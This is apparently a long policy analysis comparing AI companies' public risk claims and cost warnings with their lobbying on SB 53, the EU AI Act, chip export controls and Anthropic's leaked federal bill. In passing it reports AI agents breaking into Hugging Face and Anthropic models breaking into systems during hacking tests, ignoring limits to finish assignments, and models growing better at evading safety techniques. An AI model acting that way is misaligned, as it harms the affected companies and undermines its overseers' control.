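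If all this takes 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate, the total is $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold and 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion. It would be noticeable for the smallest companies the law covers but trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The departures that opponents of SB 1047 predicted have not followed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, both released much stronger models in 2026, and investors were willing to buy Anthropic's shares in November. This is decent evidence that a transparency law doesn't drive leading developers away. It's much weaker evidence that the law had no effect on innovation, because AI companies are growing so fast that a moderate cost wouldn't be noticeable. If a law had meant that a company's revenue grew 4.4 times in a year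 instead of 4.8 times, the company would still have looked extremely successful.

From January 1, 2027, the law requires annual official reports on critical safety incidents, whistleblower disclosures, and whether its definitions need updating. None of these reports is about the cost of compliance, so legislators who want to know whether opponents were right will have to ask companies for the figures, preferably including staff hours and any releases that the law delayed.

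### Which models the threshold covers

On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in SB 53. Most people had assumed that the threshold covered all the leading models. Some of the models below it had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute.

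Anthropic is still covered by the law despite the disclosure, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But many of the duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report and a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a "frontier model," and must report critical safety incidents that involve one. For models below the threshold, the law only encourages companies to report incidents. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also tied to frontier models. Most of the 2026 Claude models could therefore be outside these rules, although Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway.

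The law counts all the computing used on a model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from trial and error. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. A model can stay under 10^26 operations in its first stage of training but exceed that number in total, so any figure a company gives needs to include the later stages too.

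The threshold also becomes weaker over time. Algorithmic efficiency has been growing about sixfold a year, by the estimate of Ho and colleagues. If that continues, the computing power needed for a model that takes 10^26 operations today will be:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

Developers may use the computing power they save to train larger models, and some will then cross the law's threshold anyway. But in two years, a smaller company could match today's best models with about 3 percent of the computing power that triggers the law.

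Opponents overestimated the burden, and supporters overestimated how many models they would learn about. Brookings, a think tank, said that five to eight companies would be covered. It also said that the threshold, 10^26 operations, was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, which was a large exaggeration. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about a fifth of the threshold. SB 1047 used the same threshold until 2027, so it would also have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, despite its reputation as the strict bill.

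California could fix this, but not quickly. Another concession to opponents removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They mostly can't, because developers of closed models have largely stopped publishing their training compute.

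The EU's threshold is ten times lower: its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using it to set limits on AI development. More efficient algorithms wouldn't weaken a limit based on loss, because loss measures what a model has learned rather than the computation used to train it. But it doesn't capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit by shifting effort to that stage.

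### The EU AI Act

The best-known figure for the cost of the EU's AI Act, €31 billion over five years, comes from a July 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation. The center also warned that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Its calculation started from a study that the European Commission had ordered, which estimated that compliance could add about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system.

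The researchers behind the Commission's study objected. Their 17 percent was for high-risk systems built by companies that had none of the required procedures in place, and the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. If the true share is 10 percent, an extra 17 percent on those systems adds

0.10 × 17% = 1.7%

to spending on AI as a whole, and less if some companies already do part of the work. The headline figure treated a cost that a minority of systems might face as if it applied to nearly all of them.

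Neither estimate can be checked against actual costs yet, because the high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They are also the wrong figures for judging how the Act affects companies like OpenAI. The Commission's original proposal didn't include the duties for developers of general-purpose models, so a 2021 estimate of the Act's cost, such as the €31 billion figure, couldn't have covered them.

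In 2023, Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI stayed and could evidently comply with the final law, so the threat should be recorded as "void" because its condition was not met. The threat may still have influenced the negotiations, which is presumably why executives make such threats.

Several companies criticized the Code of Practice and then signed it. In early 2025 Google's top policy executive called a draft a step in the wrong direction. Google announced in July that it would sign, but still warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, and Mistral signed the code the same month. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

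The critics who signed may still have believed their warnings. The drafts changed during the negotiations, and a company that doesn't sign must show regulators some other way that it complies with the Act. By signing, Google showed only that it preferred the code to that alternative. Meta's refusal is somewhat better evidence that it believed its own warning, since it gave up an easier way to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it's too early to say what they cost either company.

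### The "patchwork" argument

Companies that want federal law to override state laws usually warn of a "patchwork", a word OpenAI used in its letter about SB 1047. They argue that 50 states will pass 50 different laws, and that the cost of following them all will slow American companies down.

The forecast about the number of laws has been fairly accurate. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all enacted rules for advanced AI developers within about 15 months. The claim about cost is more doubtful because it depends on the laws conflicting, and so far they mostly overlap. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York's disclosure statement and Connecticut's quarterly summaries add work, but neither prevents a company from obeying the other states' laws.

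Following the strictest rule has drawbacks. A company may know much less about an incident after 72 hours than after 15 days. Lawyers will also have to compare definitions state by state, though the developers with the heaviest duties can afford that work.

California also tried to limit duplication with federal rules. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with California's.

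A patchwork of state laws would be much more expensive if several states required their own audits of the same model, or if one state required something that another prohibited. People who warn about a patchwork could make their claim testable by predicting, for example, that by the end of 2027 at least two states will impose requirements that no single procedure can satisfy.

Many of the state AI laws that people count as part of a patchwork deal with matters such as deepfakes and automated hiring, which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI said states had a role to play on both subjects and offered to help write the laws. If a company wants the federal government to take over only the regulation of frontier models, it can't fairly count those laws as part of the problem. If it wants the federal government to take over the rest as well, it needs a different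 argument from OpenAI's in 2024.

### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, and US export controls bar it from selling the best ones to China. The company has claimed both that these rules cost it a great deal and that its chips weren't being smuggled into China. The second claim is about the benefits of regulation, because if no chips are reaching China through other countries, stricter controls on those countries would cost money and achieve nothing.

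Nvidia's claims about what regulation would cost it were fairly accurate. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia told investors in a securities filing to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. The estimate was about 22 percent too high, which is reasonably close for an upper limit. The $10.5 billion in the title is lost revenue: about $2.5 billion for the quarter that had just ended and $8 billion for the next. This was a real cost to Nvidia, though lost revenue is always more than lost profit.

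The denials of smuggling were much less reliable. A June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compares several of them with criminal cases brought by the Justice Department. The table also includes what Nvidia's Jensen Huang later told the committee under questioning.

| Date | Claim | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2025 | Huang: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Huang had known since 2024 that the US was investigating a customer, Megaspeed |
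| November 20, 2025 | Huang again denies diversion | Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June; the Justice Department announced arrests over chip exports the same day |
| December 2025 | Nvidia calls a reported smuggling scheme "far-fetched" | Prosecutors described exports and attempted exports of $160 million in chips |
| April 30, 2026 | Huang: Nvidia's market share in China has "dropped to zero" | Prosecutors had charged three people in March over $510 million in servers |
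| December 3, 2026 | Huang: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | — |

In May 2025 Huang supported his claim that AI chips were not being diverted to China by saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be putting one in a backpack (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). That was true of the largest system, but Nvidia's chips also come in smaller servers. By December, according to Tom's Hardware, people who knew of the smuggling were saying that smugglers preferred servers with eight chips because they were easier to move in secret. When Huang made his claim in May, he had just welcomed President Trump's decision to scrap rules meant to stop diversion through other countries, and the claim helped justify that decision.

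Huang's answers to the Senate make the November denial hard to defend. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia learned sometime after 2024 that Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An investigation and a customer's reluctance to be inspected are both evidence of smuggling, though neither proves it. The claim that there was "no evidence" was therefore doubtful in May 2025 and false by late November, when prosecutors had made arrests.

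Huang's April 2026 claim is harder to judge. He could have meant that Nvidia's legal sales to China had ended, which smuggled chips wouldn't contradict. Culper Research, a short seller, alleged that China still drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, but short sellers profit when a share price falls, so their figures need checking too.

Nvidia says that it obeyed the law and that the chips were diverted after it sold them. It sells chips to computer makers, which build servers and sell them to data centers and cloud companies. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang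 or Nvidia. The company has also developed technology to help locate its chips and created new compliance posts.

The repeated "believed" in Huang's statement matters legally because parts of the export rules depend on what a company knew. The government's guidance warns that a seller who ignores unexplained red flags may be treated as having known. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists some possible red flags. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. It had no customers or experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed at least a massive compliance failure, but leaves it to investigators to determine what Nvidia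 knew.

Huang's denials were thus inaccurate, but whether they were insincere remains unsettled. They also mattered to pending legislation. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that Warren accused Huang at the hearing of lobbying hard to remove chip controls that Congress was considering in its annual defense bill in late 2025. Nobody yet knows how many chips reached China, so the damage from relying on the denials can't be measured. Nvidia's accurate numbers came from filings and earnings reports, where investors could sue over a mistake, while the "no evidence" claims came in press interviews.

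### Predicted and actual costs in other industries

AI laws are so new that the best evidence about cost predictions comes from older kinds of regulation. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predicted total cost was clearly too high for 12 of the rules and clearly too low for 6.

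Most of these predictions came from regulators, who have less reason than companies to exaggerate but depend on them for much of their information. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper sent to the White House budget office, points out that companies have an incentive to overestimate the costs they report. The data are often confidential, so nobody else can verify them. Agencies also often forget to subtract costs that earlier rules already imposed.

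Harrington and colleagues also found less cynical explanations. Companies sometimes discovered unforeseen, cheaper ways to comply, especially when a rule gave them a financial incentive to reduce pollution and let them choose how. In other cases, the rule reduced pollution less than regulators expected, because they had misjudged how much pollution there would have been without it or because some companies didn't fully comply. Both the total cost and the benefit were then lower than predicted.

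If most new Claude models fall below SB 53's computing threshold, the law will cost Anthropic less than predicted, because Anthropic will have to report on fewer models. The lower cost is a benefit only if the law still achieves its purpose with fewer models covered.

These findings justify some skepticism about high cost estimates for AI laws, but they don't justify cutting every estimate by the same percentage. A quarter of the predictions in the study were too low. Pollution rules mostly require companies to buy equipment, which engineers are good at making cheaper. The main cost of a strict AI law might be delay, which is harder to reduce through engineering. A rule that held up every release by three months would cost a leading developer far more than its compliance staff's salaries, especially if a foreign competitor didn't have to wait.

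### Products that never launch

Harrington and colleagues counted only direct costs, such as equipment. The best argument for taking industry's warnings seriously is that the largest costs may never appear in anyone's accounts. If a founder starts a different company because of a bill, or a developer quietly abandons an open model because its lawyers are nervous, there is no recorded expense to count. Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA were mostly warning about losses of this kind.

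Such losses can be large. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied Google's app store before and after the EU's data protection law, GDPR, took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by half. Some of the vanished apps were presumably ones that few people used or that mishandled their users' data, so not all of this was a loss. But the part that was a loss would not appear in a total of what companies spent on compliance.

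Some AI companies have withheld or delayed products in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model that handled images as well as text there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU ten months later. Data protection law probably explains more of this than the AI Act, whose duties for developers hadn't begun, and a small company may also launch late in a region because it is busy. Still, anyone can log release dates by region and see whether the gap grows as new rules take effect. This method won't work for California, because companies seldom withhold a product from a single state.

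Lobbyists benefit when they warn that a law would prevent new products, since nobody can prove whether a product would have existed. The benefits of a law can be just as hard to see, because an attack that a safety rule prevented leaves no trace either. Legislators would prejudge the question if they accepted unmeasured losses on one side while demanding proof on the other. A company that expects a bill to kill a product could tell legislators, in confidence if necessary, which product it is and when it was due to launch. If the bill fails and the product still doesn't appear, legislators will have reason to give the company's next warning less weight.

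## Testing whether claims move with lobbying positions

A company's claims and its lobbying can change together even if neither causes the other, because both may result from the founders' beliefs, a recent incident or a change of president. Three comparisons help separate these causes. Comparing several companies at one time holds the news and the politics fixed, but the companies still differ in their leaders, products and customers. Following one company over the years keeps its leaders mostly the same while the evidence and the politics change, so the order of events matters. Comparing what a company tells investors and legislators in the same few months holds nearly everything but the audience fixed, though securities law also affects what companies tell investors.

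### Five developers at three dates

Any comparison of companies depends heavily on the rule used to sort them. Here, a company "stresses" severe risk if its most senior speaker on AI told lawmakers that year that AI could do severe harm and that preventing it was a priority. If nobody from the company addressed lawmakers, its public statements count instead. A company "plays down" the risk if it dismisses it or barely mentions it.

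A company "supports" binding rules if it requested or backed a specific legal duty on developers, such as a license, a mandatory test or the requirements of SB 53. It "opposes" them if it asked officials to reject, weaken or override such a duty. If it did both in the same year, the public request counts. An asterisk marks a company whose last clear position is carried over from an earlier date.

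| | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses risk, supports rules | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | 2: Anthropic, xAI* | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI* |
| Stresses risk, opposes rules | 1: Google | 1: Google | 1: Google* |
| Plays down risk, supports rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays down risk, opposes rules | 1: Meta | 2: OpenAI, Meta | 1: Meta* |

Claims and positions match in 12 of the 15 entries. The other three are Google's. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year Google was also lobbying against strict EU duties for general-purpose models. xAI's 2023 entry is based on an open letter that Elon Musk signed in March, four months before he announced the company. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause.

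None of the five developers played down the risk while asking for binding rules. The nearest case is IBM, which isn't one of the five. O'Brien reported that IBM's privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress in May 2023 for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Twelve out of 15 sounds impressive, but five companies are too few to support a firm statistical result. In 2025 two of the five played down risk and three opposed rules. If the labels had nothing to do with each other, the chance that both companies in the first group would also be in the second is

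(3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.3

or about one in three. Even a perfect match, with the same two companies on one side of both questions and the same three on the other, would happen by luck one time in ten. Researchers usually want the odds to be below one in twenty.

Pooling the three dates gives 15 entries but does not solve the problem, because the entries are not independent. They are five companies counted three times, the same elections, product launches and incidents affected all five, and four of the entries carry an old position forward. All four "plays down" entries fall among the seven "opposes" entries, which would happen by chance about 2.6 percent of the time if the entries were independent. That figure also depends on how one entry is scored. OpenAI asked Congress for licensing in 2023 while lobbying in Brussels to weaken the AI Act, and counting Brussels instead would raise the figure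 to 5.1 percent.

OpenAI is the only company that changes rows. The other four stay in the same row, which would be expected whether their leaders have stable beliefs or the companies have stable interests. Testing whether claims move with positions therefore requires looking at what happened within individual companies, and OpenAI is the obvious one to start with.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

| | May 2023 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
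|---|---|---|---|
| What Altman said about risk | The risks grow with the power of the systems | AGI will bring "new risk areas," but the good will far outweigh the bad | Leading models are powerful enough to be dangerous |
| Evidence at the time | ChatGPT was six months old, and severe harm was mostly theoretical | OpenAI's tests suggested its models could soon help novices with biological threats | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its newest model had a "Critical" cyber rating |
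| Who held power | Democratic president and Senate, Republican House | Republican president and Congress | Republican president and Congress |
| What Altman asked for | A federal agency to license and audit powerful models | Regulation that "does not slow us down" | Regulation and independent testing before release |

The request did OpenAI little harm in the short run in 2023. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Altman was speaking to a receptive audience. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by saying that companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before release.

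Two years later, Altman told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term. The same day, he called pre-release approval "disastrous." Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, gave the risks one short paragraph, ending with the reassurance that "we red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency." (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its flaws.) Much of the rest was about growth. He said that ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year, and that OpenAI had joined the president in announcing a $500 billion investment in infrastructure.

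Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that safety hardly came up in Altman's 2025 testimony, though it had come up dozens of times in 2023. Goldman reasonably attributed some of the difference to the hearing's focus on beating China and to the mostly friendly senators.

If Altman's warnings had followed the evidence, they should have grown stronger at each date. The systems were much more capable in 2025 than in 2023, and in February 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Yet his warnings grew weaker, and he asked for less. In Altman's defense, two years of heavy use had brought no disaster. That is a decent reason to worry less about the models of 2025, but a weaker one to worry less about AGI, which he expected within four years.

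The change of government may explain Altman's 2025 testimony, but it can't explain why he returned to calling for regulation in 2026, when the same president and party were in power. By then OpenAI had caused a serious incident of its own, the public had turned against AI, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Any of these could have changed his message, and comparing dates can't separate their effects. In November 2025, six months after the hearing and under the same government, OpenAI published a post that described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. This suggests that the 2025 testimony depended more on the occasion than on Altman's beliefs.

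OpenAI's positions on specific bills changed much less than its general statements did. It tried to weaken the EU's AI Act in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and welcomed New York's RAISE Act only when the governor was signing it. So between 2023 and 2025, its general statements moved closer to the positions it had already taken in lobbying. Its letters about particular bills were a better guide to its 2025 testimony than its statements at the 2023 hearing were.

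For the same reason, the September 2026 call will be stronger evidence once OpenAI backs a particular bill that might pass. According to Curi, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, called the company's autumn proposals vague and said OpenAI ultimately wanted to block states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had engaged with both parties, the administration and statehouses, which doesn't really address his criticism.

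### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's warnings have changed less than its policy requests. Amodei's public statements have been consistently alarming, and he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

Amodei's requests for regulation weakened and then grew stronger again. In July 2023 he told senators that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and airplanes do. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm approval, and in 2025 it backed transparency laws. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research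 that speeds up the other three). The government could block a model that failed.

The essay gives Anthropic's own account of these changes. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. He adds in a footnote that Anthropic had this problem with its own safety framework, where requirements that matter very little can end up taking "95% of our compliance efforts." Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's framework. Anthropic therefore chose transparency laws to gather evidence, and asked for more regulation once it had that evidence, most importantly Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

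This is a sensible theory of regulation, but the history leaves out the mandatory testing that Amodei requested in 2023, when the evidence was thinner than in 2025. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and Anthropic may have learned from a year of running its own framework how hard the tests were to write. Alternatively, pre-release testing may have been easier to endorse when no bill required it. The essay says that transparency measures "felt like all that was possible," which is a judgment about politics rather than risk.

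In 2026 the companies' warnings came before their policy requests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and asked for blocking powers in June. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons was the break-in, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria."

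We would expect this order if beliefs about risk drive the positions. A company that had settled on a policy and then looked for an alarming claim to promote it would more likely have made the request first. The order isn't conclusive, because Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos Preview. But the June request also came at an odd time for a company trying to please investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a stock offering, and days later its chief executive asked for the government to have the power to block its products.

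### The leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Readers can compare the draft with those proposals.

The draft's rules for evaluators are plainly weaker than what Amodei proposed in June. He wanted evaluators to be either a government agency or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects. Under the draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that these evaluators could certify themselves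 and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

The June essay and the draft bill are closer on blocking models. The essay asked for safeguards against political favoritism, and Anthropic had reason to want them, since President Trump had said in February that he was ordering federal agencies to stop using its technology. As a safeguard, the draft required the Commerce Department to convince a federal judge, before stopping a model, that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model.

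The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected that it doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. These terms go well beyond protection against favoritism.

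Preemption caused much of the anger, because Anthropic had broadly opposed it. But Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates prefer, would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security. He also thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act by covering containment failures and automated research.

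*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his answer with objections. Cimino wrote that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and had left out ideas too new to put into law. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state safety laws, and he promised to revise the wording on preemption.

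Mowshowitz replied that this was not a very strong standard, and that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. That seems right. Cimino's answer about new ideas explains why the draft had nothing about slowing down, which Amodei had proposed only in September. It doesn't explain the draft's approach to evaluators, because government inspection was already in the June essay.

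The critics and Anthropic disagree most about why the draft was weak. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed, and that the company was protecting itself while under attack from the executive branch. Cimino describes a balance between acting quickly in an emergency and preventing abuse of a substantial power. Both explanations can be true, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to fear a hostile government, and abuse is a reasonable worry about any law that lets officials shut down a company's main product.

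Anthropic didn't soften its warnings to match the draft bill. Around the same time, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI might be able to improve itself without any human help by 2027. His claim makes the company look inconsistent, because a bill that only Congress could update is a poor fit for a technology that may change that fast. But it is also evidence that Anthropic doesn't adjust its risk claims to suit its lobbying, since a company doing that would have had reason to sound calmer in October.

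The position moved back within weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the whole field. He added that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and shouldn't weaken the right to sue AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passages on these last two points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

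The criticism is the most likely reason for that change, since nothing comparable to the July break-in had happened in between. The principles are also an outline, and the October draft showed how much of an Anthropic essay can be missing from an Anthropic bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. Legislators who want to know Anthropic's position should wait for the revised text.

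### What investors and legislators heard in 2026

The offering documents allow a comparison over a few months, but so far mainly for one company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, that Anthropic published its filing in October, and that OpenAI's listing is now expected next year. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Risk factors therefore take up about 28 percent of Anthropic's document and at most 15 percent of SpaceX's, though page counts show little about what either company believes.

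In September, before anyone outside Anthropic had seen its filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor that gave no guarantee that the company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization." The filing's actual warning of existential risks was similar. Anthropic also told investors that some people inside the company share this concern, that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills quotes its admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

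Investors did get a vaguer warning than the public had. Ortutay compares the filing with Amodei's statement a month earlier that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The passage she quotes from the filing includes the same fear, that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale," but no date. Lawyers have good reasons to avoid dates, but a shareholder would presumably want to know the chief executive's timeline.

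Anthropic told investors and legislators nearly opposite things about regulation. It told investors that safety measures falling behind "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm." This lists regulatory intervention as a risk, while Amodei was asking legislators to intervene. The format explains most of the difference, because a risk factor has to describe what could hurt shareholders, and a rule can hurt them even if the company sincerely thinks the country needs it.

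The statements about self-improving AI are harder to reconcile. In September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all." As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic makes it the core of its business plan, calls it "closing the loop," and tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Then in November Amodei asked for a legal speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI.

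Anthropic could believe, without contradiction, that it must keep up while others race and that everyone would be better off if a law stopped the race, as many people feel about arms races. Anthropic also told both audiences that it wouldn't slow down alone. The September essay made pacing depend on industry-wide coordination, and Mowshowitz found the same condition in the filing. But a legislator who heard only "if at all" would have badly underestimated how much Anthropic's future, by its own account, depends on what it was warning about.

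Anthropic has also made large spending commitments for computing. Mills puts them at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent in three months. Pacing, as Amodei defines it, wouldn't stop training or technical progress, and customers would still need computing power to run existing models. Still, when Anthropic proposes a long slowdown, legislators should know that these commitments make it more expensive for Anthropic than for a company without them.

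Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins during its hacking tests differ in a less obvious way. In August the company wrote publicly that misalignment in its models had played a part. In October, Mills reports, it told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Both statements can be accurate, because a model that attacks a real company to finish its assignment ignores limits that people care about without having a goal of its own. But the October statement, which went to people deciding whether to buy shares, is more reassuring.

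Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, finds the filing full of contradictions. Most of them also appear in Amodei's essays. The founders' letter to shareholders and the essays for policymakers both promise enormous benefits and then warn of enormous risks. Lawmakers complained to Curi that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senators and investors heard both messages from Anthropic. If the company were fitting its message to each audience, senators should have heard mostly doom and investors mostly prosperity. The messages differed instead in how specific the warnings were and in what the company said it needed to do.

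The same test isn't yet possible for OpenAI because its offering document isn't public. Altman's 2025 Senate testimony is a partial substitute. It included user numbers, falling prices and plans for data centers, and would have needed few changes to serve as a pitch to investors. When OpenAI publishes a filing, its risk factors will be worth comparing with the corresponding paragraph of his testimony.

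### Which way the errors lean

All the tests so far compare statements with other statements. A further test is to check whether the companies' claims were accurate. If companies shade their claims to help their lobbying, those that want rules should err by overstating the speed and danger of AI progress, and those that oppose rules should err by understating both or overstating the cost of the rules.

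The table lists eleven claims and promises that turned out to be wrong, late or very inaccurate, made by companies that had a lobbying position at about the same time. The last column shows whether the error would have helped the company attract customers or investors.

| Claim or promise | How it was off | Position at about that time | Helps the position? | Helps business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
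| Amodei, 2023: algorithms double in efficiency each year | Progress understated | Mandatory testing | No | No |
| Amodei, 2023: extraordinary insights in many sciences by July 2026 | A little too fast | Mandatory testing | Yes | Yes |
| Google, 2023: a safety report with each major release | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Against strict EU duties | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety falls behind | Withdrawn | Mandatory testing | No | Yes |
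| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Too fast | Endorsed SB 1047 | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun, 2024: no threat, because language models can't plan | Ability understated | Meta criticized SB 1047 | Yes | No |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writing 90 percent of code within six months | Too fast | Government testing, transparency laws | Yes | Yes |
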